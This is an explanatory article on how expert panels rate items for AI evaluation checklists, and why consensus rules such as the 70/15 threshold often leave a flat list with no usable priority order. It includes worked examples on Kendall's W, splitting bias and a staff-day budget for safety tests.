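# Getting usable priorities from experts when they rate every item on an AI evaluation checklist critical

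## How expert panels build AI evaluation checklists

An AI evaluation is a structured test of what an AI system can do, how it behaves, or what harm it could cause. The items on an evaluation checklist are the tests that a developer or regulator should run, the risks they should assess, or the details they should publish about their tests. Checklists exist for clinical trials of medical AI, for reports on whether a model could help someone make a chemical or biological weapon, and for narrower uses such as software that reads ultrasound scans.

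Evidence often doesn't settle which items belong on an AI evaluation checklist, so the people writing it turn to expert elicitation, which means using structured procedures to collect and combine experts' judgements. They gather candidate items from published literature and existing frameworks, then recruit a panel of experts to rate every item for importance over several rounds. They keep each item that enough of the panel rated highly. In many such exercises the panel rates nearly everything highly, so nearly everything stays. A team with too little time for the whole list then can't tell from it what to do first or what to drop.

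### Where the items come from

CONSORT-AI, a checklist for reporting clinical trials of medical AI, began with a search of a trial registry. In *Reporting guidelines for clinical trial reports for interventions involving artificial intelligence* (2020), Liu, Cruz Rivera and colleagues report finding 316 trials of AI systems, only seven of which had published results. They drew reporting points from those trials and from an earlier review of AI in medical imaging, consulted their steering group and 19 other experts, and produced a list of 29 candidate items.

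Later teams have had more existing work to draw on. For a checklist on AI that assists ultrasound-guided anaesthesia, Zhang, Ferry and colleagues (2025), in *Guidance for reporting artificial intelligence technology evaluations for ultrasound scanning*, collected 33 guidelines, excluded 11 on other specialties, and condensed the remaining 22 into 43 items. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts about 24 categories of AI risk. The categories came from a repository that classifies 1,725 risks from 74 earlier frameworks.

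Panels usually receive a prepared list and comment on it. In *Checklist Approach to Developing and Implementing AI in Clinical Settings*, for instance, the researcher wrote the first set of questions and the panellists refined them. Most organisers also let panellists propose additions, and the CONSORT-AI panel proposed 12.

Some checklists involve experts without asking them to rate items. One is STREAM, a 28-item standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological weapons capabilities. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) describe building it from an earlier checklist that one of them had written, then revising it after comments from 23 outside experts. They aimed to spare evaluators unnecessary work, and they removed components that gave readers no clear information. The drafters made these cuts themselves, whereas a rating exercise uses the panel's ratings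 and a threshold to decide which items to remove.

### The Delphi study

Most rating exercises of this kind take the form of a Delphi study, in which experts answer the same questions in several anonymous rounds, see the group's earlier answers, and may revise their own. Researchers at RAND, an American policy research organisation, devised the method in the late 1940s and early 1950s for military forecasting. Medicine has been its largest user since the 1980s. Khodyakov, Grant and colleagues (2023), in *RAND Methodological Guidance for Conducting and Critically Appraising Delphi Panels*, list four defining features:

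- **Anonymity.** Panellists do not know who gave which answer. This weakens the pull of dominant personalities and lets people change their minds without losing face.
- **Rounds.** The panel answers at least twice. Published studies run from two to seven rounds, and two or three generally suffice. Further rounds drive people to drop out, and some of those who stay give in to the majority just to finish.
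- **Feedback.** Between rounds the organisers show panellists how their answers compare with everyone else's, often with a digest of the comments.
- **Statistical summary.** The organisers compute the group's answer from the individual ones, for example as a median, a measure of spread, or the share of ratings above a certain point.

In a classical Delphi study, the panel names the issues itself by answering free-text questions in the opening round. Checklist developers commonly replace that round with a list they have prepared and call the result a "modified" Delphi.

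*Improving outcome reporting in clinical trial reports and protocols* (Butcher, Monsour and colleagues, 2019) is a detailed protocol for developing a medical, non-AI checklist, but its steps are typical. The team had 70 preliminary items. In round one, panellists score each item, comment on it and suggest new ones. In round two, they see their own earlier score, the spread of the group's scores, the comments and a summary of the published evidence, then score again. Round three repeats this so that items suggested in round one also get two ratings. About 15 to 20 people then meet for two days to discuss the remaining items and vote on each.

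Under this protocol, both the items the panel accepts and those it cannot agree on go forward to the meeting. The survey rounds remove an item only if a large majority rates it unimportant, which seldom happens to items that specialists have already picked from the literature.

### The nine-point scale and the 70/15 rule

Butcher and colleagues used a rating scale that recurs across the field. It runs from 1 to 9 in three bands:

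| Rating | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | Of limited importance |
| 4 to 6 | Important but not critical |
| 7 to 9 | Critical |

The scale comes from GRADE, a working group that sets methods for judging medical evidence. On this scale, "critical" means that an expert rated the item 7, 8 or 9.

To turn ratings into a list, the organisers need a consensus threshold, the share of the panel that must give an item a top rating for it to stay. A common choice, the 70/15 rule, keeps an item if at least 70% of the panel rate it 7 to 9 and fewer than 15% rate it 1 to 3. On a panel of ten, that means at least seven experts in the top band and no more than one in the bottom band. The reverse rule drops an item if at least 70% rate it 1 to 3 and fewer than 15% rate it 7 to 9. Any other result counts as no consensus.

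Williamson, Altman and colleagues (2012) offered the rule in *Developing core outcome sets for clinical trials* as an example of how a team might define agreement. They reasoned that an item should be kept only if a majority think it critical and only a small minority think it matters little. The 70% condition secures the majority, and the 15% condition guards against overriding a sizeable group of dissenters. Williamson and colleagues conceded that the choice of thresholds is "somewhat subjective" and thought it more important that researchers write the definition down beforehand, so that they cannot later pick one that suits their own beliefs.

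The 70/15 rule comes from work on core outcome sets. A core outcome set is an agreed minimum of results that every trial in a field should measure and report, though trials may measure more. The rule works reasonably well for deciding whether each outcome belongs in that minimum. Its rationale doesn't address how long the list may grow or which outcome a trial should choose if it can measure only one.

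Other teams use different thresholds. *Current validation practice undermines surgical AI development* (2025) began with a panel of 60 experts and kept only items with more than 80% agreement in the final rounds. *Extension of the Consolidated Criteria for Reporting Qualitative Research Guideline* describes a planned checklist for research that uses language models. Its panel rates items on a five-point scale, and an item is kept if more than 75% of the panel call it desirable or essential. The choice of scale and threshold can change which items survive. But all these rules apply to one item at a time, so a panel can still pass every item.

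Zhang and colleagues asked their panel to rate on a four-point scale whether each item should be included, and accepted an item once 75% answered "definitely include". Seventeen items passed in the first round and six in the second, and the panel rejected none in either round. The steering group also kept the other 23, because at least 71% of the panel had answered "definitely" or "probably" include for each one. After some merging, the final checklist had 40 items, compared with 43 at the start. Outside AI, *Reporting of dog-assisted intervention trials* describes a panel that was given 85 items. After one round, 64 had met the threshold for inclusion and none had met the threshold for exclusion.

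### One rating, three questions

A single importance rating often has to answer three separate questions.

Whether to include an item on the list is a yes-or-no question. An expert can answer it without looking at any other item, and can say yes to every item. Importance is a matter of degree, roughly how much would be lost if nobody did the item. A priority order sets which items get time and money first and which go without if resources run out. It depends on how much time and money each item needs, what else is on the list and how much is available, so nobody can work it out from one item alone.

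Whether an item belongs on a checklist, how important it is, and whether it should come first are separate questions. CONSORT-AI tells researchers to indicate in the title or abstract that a trial involves AI. That clearly belongs on the list and takes only a few words, but few people would call it the most important fact about a trial. A test of whether a model assists with biological weapons might be the most important item on a list and still not come first, if the team ran it last month on a nearly identical model and has no reason to expect a different result.

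Some questionnaires combine importance and inclusion in a single rating. *Development of START-EDI guidelines for reporting equality, diversity and inclusion in research*, a protocol for another reporting checklist, uses a scale on which 7 to 9 means that an item is "important and critical" and should be included, 4 to 6 that it should be discussed, and 1 to 3 that it should be left out. A panellist who thinks an item is only moderately important but should be included could accurately rate its importance as 5, but that would send it to a discussion the panellist thinks unnecessary. The panellist can vote to include the item only by rating it as critical.

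Asking experts to rate each item on separate criteria is an established option. Khodyakov and colleagues describe one type of Delphi in which panellists rate policy options for importance, desirability and feasibility, and another in which doctors first rate whether a treatment is appropriate and then, for the appropriate ones, whether it is necessary. Separate ratings make the questionnaire longer, and Khodyakov and colleagues warn that rating the same item on several criteria can become too burdensome.

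CONSORT-AI partly separated rating items from selecting them. Its panel rated importance on the nine-point scale, and 31 of the participants then met, reviewed those ratings, and voted on whether to include each item, with an 80% threshold. They began with 41 candidates, and the finished checklist has 14 new items. That is a much sharper cut than Zhang and colleagues made, but the two exercises differ in too many ways to attribute the difference to the separate vote alone.

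Even a careful measure of importance does not settle which items should come first. Saeri and colleagues asked experts to estimate how severe the harm from each risk might be under two scenarios, which is far more informative than a rating from 1 to 9. They did not ask which mitigations would work or what they would cost. They acknowledge that their ordering therefore reflects perceived danger, and that decision-makers might want to focus on severe risks that available tools can address.

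### Why the difference matters more for AI tests

Confusing inclusion with priority does limited damage in a reporting checklist, because an author can usually address every item, even when there are 40. McCaslin and colleagues wrote model answers for their own standard and found that many items take only a few sentences. Still, *Mapping and Quality Appraisal of Artificial Intelligence Preferential Reporting Checklists* names the length of one such checklist, STARD-AI, as a possible barrier to its use.

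Each item on a list of tests to run can take weeks of skilled work. McCaslin and colleagues note that developers produce their model reports on aggressive commercial schedules, and that the people running and reviewing dangerous-capability tests often work under "intense time pressure", which makes errors more likely. Saeri and colleagues cite the risk management framework of NIST, the US standards agency, on the need for organisations to triage, since resources are finite and risks vary in severity.

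Limited computing time can also force researchers to choose among cases. *AI Rater Discrimination Depends on Scoring Protocol in Complex Clinical Decision-Making* (2026) tested AI systems as graders of treatment advice for type 2 diabetes. Three senior diabetologists used a modified Delphi process to agree on the definitions that generated 480 candidate cases. Each case required 5,184 grading sessions. Running all 480 would have taken about 2.5 million sessions, more than the researchers' computing resources allowed, so they ran 16. The agreed definitions did not determine which 16 to run, so the researchers also required that the cases resemble routine care and together cover the range of treatment decisions.

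### An invented example: eight tests and 100 staff-days

Suppose a team has 100 staff-days to evaluate a new model before its release. It has eight candidate tests, and ten experts have rated each one on the nine-point scale.

| Test | Cost in staff-days | Experts rating it critical (of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| A. Biological-weapons assistance | 40 | 10 |
| B. Cyberattack capability | 30 | 10 |
| C. Operating without supervision | 30 | 9 |
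| D. Deception | 25 | 9 |
| E. Resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to defeat a model's safeguards) | 20 | 9 |
| F. Privacy leaks | 15 | 8 |
| G. Discriminatory output | 15 | 8 |
| H. Harmful advice to people in distress | 25 | 8 |
| **Total** | **200** | |

At least 80% of the panel rated each test in the top band, and no expert rated any test 1 to 3, so all eight tests pass the 70/15 rule. Running all eight would take twice the resources the team has.

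The experts may well be right that all eight tests are critical, and an honest panel should then say so. But tests A, B and C together take exactly 100 days, and so do tests D, E, F, G and H. The 70/15 rule gives the team no reason to prefer either plan, although the two share no tests.

Ranking the tests by their number of critical ratings would not settle which ones the team should choose. A and B come first with ten each and use up 70 days. C, D and E then tie at nine, and the remaining 30 days are enough for any one of them but not for two. The count also measures importance poorly, because a rating of 7 adds as much to it as a rating of 9. E, with nine critical ratings, ranks above F, with eight, because of a single expert.

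## How to tell whether a checklist still sets priorities

Unlike the invented example, a published checklist rarely includes the ratings for each test. Readers usually get the final list, a description of the rounds, and a table of summary figures. These are often enough to judge whether the exercise produced a priority order or only a list of things the experts approve of.

### Checks on the published figures

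The quickest check is to compare the number of items the panel received with the number its ratings kept. If the panel kept 44 of 45, the ratings barely narrowed the list. Teams often merge items afterwards, which can shorten the list without anyone having judged an item less important, so the count should use the list as it stood before merging.

Even when most items clear the threshold, their mean ratings may still separate them. Comparing the spread of the means with the uncertainty in each mean shows whether they do. The usual measure of uncertainty is the standard error, which is the standard deviation of the ratings divided by the square root of the number of experts. If ten experts rate two tests, and each test's ratings have a standard deviation of 1 point, each mean has a standard error of about 0.32, and the gap between the means has a standard error of about 0.45. The gap should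 be roughly twice that, or 0.9 points, before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. If every mean on the list lies between 7.8 and 8.6, no two items are that far apart.

This calculation is rough. It treats the two sets of ratings as independent, although the same experts gave both. Comparing each expert's two ratings would be more exact. Organisers also choose their experts instead of sampling them at random, so a standard error is only a loose guide to how a different panel would have answered.

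Many Delphi reports give medians instead of means, and medians hide even more. Once more than half of a panel rates an item 9, its median is 9 whatever the others answered. It helps to count the items that share the top median or percentage and compare that number with how many tests the team can run. If twelve tests tie for first place and the team can run five, the list doesn't show which five to choose.

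Finally, the reasons items were removed can help show whether a panel set priorities. Removing an item that everyone understood, because the panel placed it below the rest, is evidence that it did. Organisers also remove items that duplicate others, that panellists misunderstand, or that fall outside the topic. These removals improve a checklist but reveal nothing about priority.

### Agreement on order: Kendall's W

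None of these checks shows whether the experts would put the items in the same order. The standard measure for that is Kendall's W, named after the British statistician Maurice Kendall, which runs from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical orders). Each expert ranks the items, with 1 for the most important, and the analyst adds up the ranks each item received. If the experts agree, some items collect low sums and others high ones. If they disagree, the ranks cancel out and the sums end up close together. The formula is:

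W = 12S / (m²(n³ − n))

where m is the number of experts, n is the number of items, and S is the sum of the squared differences between each item's rank sum and the average rank sum.

Suppose three experts rank four items:

| | Item A | Item B | Item C | Item D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Expert 2 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Expert 3 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| **Rank sum** | **6** | **7** | **8** | **9** |

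The average rank sum is 7.5, so S = 1.5² + 0.5² + 0.5² + 1.5² = 5. With m = 3 and n = 4, W = 60/540, or 0.11. If all three experts had ranked the items in the same order, the rank sums would have been 3, 6, 9 and 12, giving S = 45 and W = 1.

All three experts may nevertheless consider all four items critical. The 70/15 rule would then record complete agreement that the items are critical, even though experts 2 and 3 rank them in exactly opposite orders. The nine-point scale could not record the experts' full rankings, because its critical band has only three values for the four items. A report could still sort the rank sums and present A, B, C, D as the panel's ranking, but the low W indicates that this order has almost no support.

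Small panels can produce a high W by chance. If m experts order items at random, W averages 1/m, which is 0.33 for three experts and 0.05 for twenty. The 0.11 above is therefore lower than random ordering would typically give.

W also measures agreement across the whole ranking, so agreement about the lowest items can raise it even when experts disagree about the highest. Suppose three experts all put item D last, but order the others A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B. The rank sums are 6, 6, 6 and 12, and W is 0.60, even though each expert puts a different item first.

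Analysts can also calculate W from ratings, using a version of the formula that corrects for ties. If every expert gives every item a 9, this formula gives zero divided by zero, because the ratings don't put the items in any order. Either way, the calculation requires each expert's individual answers, which a table of means or percentages doesn't contain.

A strict consensus rule can't show whether a checklist sets priorities, because it tests agreement on each item separately. For some of their questions, Saeri and colleagues declared consensus only if at least 90% of answers fell within one point of the median and more than 60% fell exactly on it. Every item could pass that test with the same median.

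### The GovAI survey: 50 practices, all endorsed

*Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) reports an expert survey by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of cognitive tasks, and "AGI labs" are the companies trying to build it. GovAI invited 92 experts from AI companies, universities and civil society, and 51 responded. They rated how far they agreed that AGI labs should follow each of 50 practices, such as commissioning outside audits, on a scale from strongly disagree (−2) to strongly agree (2). This was a single survey, not a Delphi study, and it had no threshold for removing items.

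On average, respondents agreed with all 50 statements. Only 4.5% of the 2,285 ratings expressed any disagreement. A checklist of every practice that at least 70% of respondents agreed with would have included 45 of the 50. Thirty-three practices had the highest possible median, and seven tied for the highest agreement, at 98%.

The means tell a little more. These five practices come from different parts of the list:

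| Practice | Mean | Standard error | Agree | Don't know |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment before deployment | 1.90 | 0.05 | 98% | 0% |
| Third-party model audits | 1.80 | 0.07 | 98% | 0% |
| Internal review before publishing research | 1.69 | 0.09 | 98% | 0% |
| Enterprise risk management | 1.00 | 0.17 | 57% | 25% |
| Notifying other labs before deployment | 0.44 | 0.17 | 42% | 16% |

The ratings clearly distinguish the top of the list from the bottom. Risk assessment before deployment scored 1.46 points higher than notification of other labs, about eight times the standard error of that gap. The order near the top is much less certain. Third-party audits came third and internal review twelfth, but their scores differ by only 0.11, about one standard error, so a similar group of experts could easily have ranked them the other way round.

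The reason for a low score matters because respondents may not have understood the item. Enterprise risk management, a company-wide system for handling risk, would have failed a 70% threshold, but a quarter of respondents answered "I don't know", and 76% of those who gave an opinion agreed with it. Schuett and colleagues suspected that many respondents didn't know what the term meant, and wrote that they should have explained it better. Dropping the practice based on these figures could have removed an important item because it was unfamiliar.

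The averages may also hide different rankings within the panel. Respondents from AGI labs rated bug bounties (payments to outsiders who report flaws) higher than pausing development when dangerous capabilities appear, with means of 1.62 and 1.36. The other respondents rated pausing higher, with a mean of 1.91 compared with 1.36 for bug bounties. Both groups endorsed both practices. The groups were small, and the team found no statistically significant difference between sectors on any single practice, so the reversal could be due to chance.

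Schuett and colleagues suspected that their abstract statements would have received less support if they had specified exactly how to carry out each practice. The statements also gave no timing, so one respondent could have been thinking of the next year and another of the period just before AGI. The team still called the high agreement "a feature, not a bug", because others could take the widely supported practices and work out the details.

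That fits the survey's purpose, which was to learn which practices already had broad support and where more work was needed. The results show both. Respondents never had to give up one practice to get another, and nobody told them what any practice would cost. The paper also suggests that American regulators and legislators could use the findings "to prioritize different policy interventions", but the figures support only coarse priorities. A legislator could conclude that tests for dangerous capabilities have firmer expert backing than a duty to notify rival labs, but could not use the figures to choose between those tests and outside audits.

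In 2025 The Unjournal, which commissions public evaluations of research, published two reviews of the survey. Pacchiardi and Reinstein (2025), in *Evaluation Summary and Metrics*, report that both reviewers rated the survey highly. One of them questioned how the team selected its statements. Some came from what labs were already doing or planning to do, and more than 40% of respondents worked at labs. The Unjournal quotes the reviewer as saying this could produce a result "where statements selected from labs practices are agreed on by labs themselves". The reviews also suggested stating a criterion for which practices to include.

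Lab respondents had a higher overall mean (1.54) than those from civil society (1.36) or academia (1.16). This is consistent with that criticism, but equally consistent with the team's suggestion that people closer to the technology endorse the practices more strongly.

The other reviewer's objection bears more directly on priorities. This reviewer argued that the statements mostly capture "agreement in principle" and spare respondents the trade-offs of real governance. The Unjournal's *Unjournal evaluation of towards best practices in AGI safety* includes the question of whether respondents would still support red teaming (hiring people to attack a model and find its flaws) or third-party audits if these significantly delayed product releases. A better selection of statements might have lowered some averages, but it would not have shown which practices the experts would keep if they couldn't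 have them all.

### "100% consensus" on a clinical checklist

Unlike the GovAI team, the team behind the Clinical AI Sociotechnical Framework set out to produce a checklist, and its results were even more uniform. *Checklist Approach to Developing and Implementing AI in Clinical Settings* (2025) reports that 35 panellists rated 45 draft questions for relevance on a five-point scale. The team counted a 4 or 5 as "relevant" and set the consensus threshold at 80% of the panel. All but one of the questions met that threshold in the first round.

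One panellist warned that people gloss over long checklists, and another wrote, "I would cut the questions in half." The team merged several stages and topics and cut the list to 34 questions to make it less cumbersome. The ratings can't have guided much of this cut, because only one question had fallen short of the threshold. All 34 questions passed in the second round, and the team then added one more.

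The paper reports this result as "100% consensus on all items", meaning that every question cleared the 80% line. Some panellists may not have found every question relevant, and the result doesn't show which questions matter most.

The team describes the checklist as a form of minimum guideline, and users answer each question with yes, no or partially done. An unranked list can serve that purpose if a hospital has time for every item.

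### High medians and hidden disagreement in education

Under a stricter rule, many items can fail to reach consensus even when typical ratings are very high. In *How AI Systems Think About Education*, Autenrieth (2026) asked 23 experts to rate the importance of 48 principles that an AI system used in teaching should embody, on a nine-point scale. The typical rating was 9 in seven of the eight themes. A principle reached consensus if at least 70% of the panel rated it 8 or 9 and the middle half of the ratings spanned no more than one point. Only 29 of the 48 principles met both conditions.

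This list sorts items in large part by how much the experts agreed on them, not just by how important they rated them. All three principles about preparing for advanced AI failed because their ratings were too spread out, even though the median for that theme was 9.

The four principles about emotional and aesthetic experience also failed, three of them with a median of 7. The panel was split on questions such as whether AI should attend to learners' emotional well-being. About 45% believed AI could improve the atmosphere for learning, and about 55% had fundamental concerns, for example about manipulation. A median of 7 may describe neither group's view. It would be a mistake to read these failures as low priorities, because they reflect disagreement among the panel.

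The same experts also ranked four profiles of how an AI system might approach teaching. None put the achievement-oriented profile first, and 82% put it last. The other three profiles received 41%, 32% and 27% of first-place rankings, and each had a median rank of 2. The experts largely agreed on which profile belonged last but not on which belonged first, a pattern that can inflate Kendall's W.

### A panel that looked for priorities and found few

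In an earlier Delphi study on AI ethics, *Exploring ethics and human rights in artificial intelligence*, Stahl, Brooks and colleagues (2023) set out to establish which ethical problems were most pressing and which remedies should come first. In the first round, 41 experts named problems and remedies in their own words. In the second, 26 experts rated the problems and 52 possible remedies on five-point scales. They rated each remedy on how desirable, feasible and probable it was.

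This panel's average ratings ranged from 2.3 to 4.7 on a five-point scale, so the top and bottom of the list were well separated. But neighbouring items often differed by less than 0.15, while the reported confidence intervals ran from 0.14 to 0.2. Stahl and colleagues therefore concluded that the data could not support an exact ranking and presented groups of items instead. That was sensible, and the true uncertainty may be larger than they reported. For a panel of 26, a margin of 0.2 either side of the mean requires a standard deviation of only about half a point, which is unusually close agreement.

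In the last round, 43 experts each chose up to three remedies for immediate action from the 15 that had scored highest. Methods for systematically testing AI systems came first with 16 votes, little more than a third of the panel. Guidelines and toolkits for project management followed with 13, and the counts then fell gradually to four each for open letters and coalitions of campaign groups. Experts who chose testing methods differed on who should carry out that remedy, naming "global experts", "Europe" and "industries" among others.

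Stahl and colleagues concluded that the study demonstrated "the difficulty of defining clear priorities". They suggested that AI may be too broad a concept for such a question, and that the problems and remedies depend too much on one another to rank separately.

The shortlist may also have contributed. The team picked the 15 remedies by averaging desirability, feasibility and probability, so a remedy that experts badly wanted but thought unlikely could score lower than a milder one already under way. No legislation made the shortlist, so an expert whose first choice was a new law could not vote for it.

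When ratings bunch at the top, a ceiling effect, the experts may still have an order in mind that a better question might bring out. This result is different because Stahl and colleagues did ask their panel to choose, and the experts disagreed. Another round of rating would be unlikely to resolve that disagreement, and an honest report would show it.

### Ratings that did pick out less important items

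Ratings can identify items that matter less. The clearest example here comes from outside AI. *Developing a guideline for clinical trial protocol content* reports a Delphi study on what the plan for a clinical trial should contain. In the first round, 56 of the 59 original items had a median of 8 or higher. The other three, personnel, logistics and budget, had medians of 6 or 7. Later rounds confirmed that these items mattered less. The panel reached consensus that budget was of low importance, and in the end it recommended leaving out personnel, logistics and a third item called "general approach".

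These items were dropped because the panel thought they mattered less, so the exercise passes the last check above. But the effect was small, because dropping four low-rated items out of 59 still leaves more than 50 with little to distinguish them.

Median ratings varied more among the 15 items that panellists proposed themselves. Seven had a median of 8 or higher, six had 6 or 7, and two (signatures and insurance) had 5 or less. Eight of the 15 were therefore below 8, compared with three of the 59 on the prepared list. The panel was evidently able to give low ratings. Perhaps the organisers had filtered out most of the weak items before the panel saw the prepared list, though panellists may also have been harder on one another's ideas.

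The results for AI are less clear. The GovAI survey and the AI ethics study both separated the top of their lists from the bottom, and the education study's ranking singled out one unpopular option. But none produced a reliable order among the top items, where a team short of time most needs one.

### How common flat lists are

In *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets* (Alderman, Palmer and colleagues, 2024), 194 participants voted on 32 candidate recommendations about the data behind medical AI. The surveys could remove an item only if at least 75% of voters wanted it excluded, and no item met that threshold in three rounds. Attendees at a two-day meeting then removed three items, leaving 29.

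The protocol for *A Core Outcome Set for Stillbirth Care* allowed a tighter threshold if participants scored many outcomes as critical. They did, and the planned threshold would have sent more than 77 outcomes to the consensus meetings, so the team tightened it after the second round.

It is much harder to say how often this happens. *How Delphi studies in the health sciences find consensus* (Schifano and Niederberger, 2025) reviewed 287 studies and found that 81% defined consensus as a percentage of experts agreeing. Every item can pass such a rule, so most of these studies could have ended with a list that sets no priorities. However, the 81% figure doesn't show how many items passed.

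The rest of the evidence is a collection of individual cases, and people looking for flat lists are more likely to notice cases that have them. Still, the problem has appeared in more than one design, with panels of 23 and 194 people and on four-point, five-point and nine-point scales. A proper estimate of how common it is would need a random sample of published exercises, recording how many items each panel received, how many passed on ratings alone, and how many the panel rejected as less important.

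## Drawing up the list of items

The people who draft the list determine much of the result before any expert rates an item. They choose which sources to search, how to word each item, how finely to divide a subject, and whether panellists can remove items. If each item on the list has already had someone argue for it, an honest panel will probably rate most of them highly.

### A list of 65 topics for assessing medical AI

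Health systems use health technology assessment to weigh the evidence on a drug, device or other technology before adopting it. The main European template is the EUnetHTA Core Model, which covers nine domains, including safety, costs and ethics. In *Health technology assessment framework for artificial intelligence-based technologies*, Di Bidino, Daugbjerg and colleagues (2024) examined whether the template suits AI.

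The initial list had 65 topics, 45 from the Core Model and 20 from a review of published work. A panel of 46 experts rated each topic twice on the nine-point scale. A topic passed if at least 70% of the experts rated it critical. Forty-eight passed, 34 from the Core Model and 14 from the review.

Di Bidino and colleagues concluded that the Core Model misses topics that matter for AI. The result supports that, and two of the additions (the accuracy of the AI model and bias in data) reached the top ten. But the panel passed the additions at about the same rate as the original topics (70% and 76%). If the team had found 40 extra topics instead of 20, the panel might well have called many of those critical too. The length of the final list therefore depends partly on how long the team kept searching.

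The panel did reject some topics. Only one organisational topic passed. Environmental topics fell short, though the team suspected that panellists lacked experience in assessing them rather than necessarily thinking them unimportant. The ratings near the top differ very little. Accuracy came first with 97.8% and the measurement of outcomes came tenth with 91.1%, a gap of about three experts.

### Why prepared lists attract high ratings

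Frameworks and published studies mostly contain topics that an earlier author thought worth including, so a list drawn from them gives the panel few weak items to rate low. This may be why the panel on clinical trial protocols gave low ratings more often to its own members' suggestions than to the prepared items.

Panellists can still rate nearly every item as important when they name the items themselves. Del Grande, Kaczorowski and Pomey (2023), in *What are the top priorities of patients and clinicians*, asked people in Quebec to name priorities for organising heart care in local clinics. The team expected most ratings to fall between 4 and 7 on a seven-point scale, because panellists had proposed every item as important.

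Wording also pushes ratings up. One item in the Quebec study was "Ensuring effective collaboration between family doctors and nurses at the clinic". Nobody wants ineffective collaboration, so a rater can score this item low only by saying that it matters less than other good things. "Ensure robust testing for cyber risks" has the same problem. "Spend 30 staff-days testing whether the model can break into a practice network" names an action and the staff time it would take, so an expert could reasonably oppose it. It is uncertain how much rewording would lower ratings, because the Quebec and Core Model studies each used one wording throughout.

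Panels also find it easier to add items than to remove them. *Methodology in core outcome set (COS) development* (Remus, Smith and Wuytack, 2021) describes a study on pregnancy-related pelvic pain in which each panellist could suggest up to three more outcomes. Removing an outcome took many people, because it left the list only if too few rated it important. Di Bidino and colleagues repeated the same 65 questions in their second round, so their panel could comment on the list but not shorten it before rating.

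When two items overlap, an expert who cares about what they share can rate both critical without having to choose between them. The balance of benefits and harms appears twice in the Core Model, under ethics and under clinical effectiveness, and both versions reached the panel's top ten. Panellists noticed the overlap only when they discussed the results.

Items also differ in breadth. "Patient safety" covers a whole field, whereas "data bias" covers one source of error. Experts can each rate patient safety critical because of a different part of it, so a broad item may get more support than any of its parts would.

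The closest experimental evidence comes from decision analysis, the study of how to make structured choices between options. If the options differ in cost by €1 million, cost should carry more weight than if they differ by €10,000. *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements* (von Nitzsch and Weber, 1993) found that people adjust their weights too little when the size of such a difference changes. The experiments varied the amount at stake, not the breadth of an item, but they suggest that people respond partly to an item's name and not just to how much depends on it.

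### Splitting one item into three

Decision analysts often ask people to give each criterion a weight, with the weights totaling 100%. If an analyst divides one criterion into three parts, the weights of the parts should add up to the original criterion's weight, because nothing about the decision has changed. In practice, the parts' combined weight tends to be higher, an effect known as splitting bias.

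Weber, Eisenführ and von Winterfeldt (1988), in *The Effects of Splitting Attributes on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurement*, described three objectives using three, four, five or six separate attributes and asked people to weight the objectives. With several weighting methods, participants gave significantly more weight to the objectives described in more detail. The researchers suggested that detail makes an objective more noticeable and easier to bring to mind.

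Later studies mostly support this. *Are objectives hierarchy related biases observed in practice?* (Marttunen, Belton and Lienert, 2018) reviewed five experiments on splitting, all of which found that it changed the weights. One of them, *The threat of weighting biases in environmental decision analysis* (Hämäläinen and Alaja, 2008), involved local residents and students in a real decision about regulating a lake and river. The bias appeared even though the researchers had told participants to avoid it.

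*Notes on the Weighting Biases in Value Trees* (Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen, 1998) raises a serious objection to the early experiments, which relied on averages across large groups. Such averages tend towards equal weights and do not describe what any one person did, so a subject with more entries could gain weight in the average even if few individuals were biased. Pöyhönen's thesis, *On Attribute Weighting in Value Trees* (1998), reports a follow-up experiment in which individuals' weights did change with the structure of the list. It also reports that a better understanding of the method could reduce the bias.

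One explanation is that people start by giving every item an equal share and then adjust too little towards their real views. *Quantifying and Mitigating the Splitting Bias and Other Value Tree-Induced Weighting Biases* builds a mathematical model on this idea.

Test B in the eight-test example, cyberattack capability, shows how this could affect an AI checklist. Suppose the drafter splits it into three tests that take 10 staff-days each and together cover the same work: finding flaws in software, writing code that exploits them, and moving through a network after breaking in. An expert dividing 100 points among all the tests believes cyber testing deserves 20. She starts from equal shares and moves halfway to her real view.

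| | Tests on the list | Equal share for cyber | Her real view | Points she gives cyber |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One cyber test | 8 | 12.5 | 20 | 16.25 |
| Three cyber tests | 10 | 30 | 20 | 25 |

Her opinion is the same in both rows, but cyber testing's points rise by more than half. The halfway adjustment is invented, and the real tendency towards equal shares may be weaker. Marttunen and colleagues examined 96 sets of weights from real environmental and energy decisions and found little sign that people weighted their main objectives equally. They suggest that the tendency may be stronger when people have little interest in the decision, as students in an experiment might. The effect can reverse if experts first weight whole groups of items and then divide each group's weight among its items.

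Importance ratings have no fixed total, so splitting an item affects them more directly. If the experts who called test B critical also call its three parts critical, cyber testing takes three of the ten places on the list instead of one of eight.

The split can also change which tests the team runs. Suppose the team tries to complete as many critical tests as it can in 100 days, starting with the shortest. With the original list, it runs F, G, E, D and H, which take all 100 days, and does no cyber testing. After the split, the three cyber tests are the shortest on the list, so the team runs them first, then F, G and E, and has too few days left for D or H. Splitting the cyber item has therefore caused the team to skip deception testing.

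### How order and length affect the answers

The order of items on a list can change which ones pass. Brookes, Chalmers and colleagues (2018), in *Impact of question order on prioritisation of outcomes*, ran a randomised trial inside a Delphi study on surgery for cancer of the oesophagus. The list had 30 clinical outcomes and 38 patient-reported ones, meaning aspects of quality of life that patients describe themselves. The researchers randomly assigned participants to see the patient-reported outcomes either first or last, and kept the order within each block the same. In the first round, 116 patients and 71 health professionals rated all 68 outcomes on a nine-point scale, with the top band counting as essential.

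Patients rated the clinical outcomes very highly in both versions, but their ratings of the patient-reported outcomes depended on the order. The median patient rated 66% of the patient-reported outcomes essential when they came first and 90% when they came after the clinical ones. Brookes and colleagues interpret this as a consistency effect, in which patients who had just rated the clinical outcomes highly kept their next ratings close to that level.

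Under the 70/15 rule, the patients who saw the patient-reported outcomes first would have kept 14 of the 38. Those who saw them last would have kept the same 14 plus 16 others.

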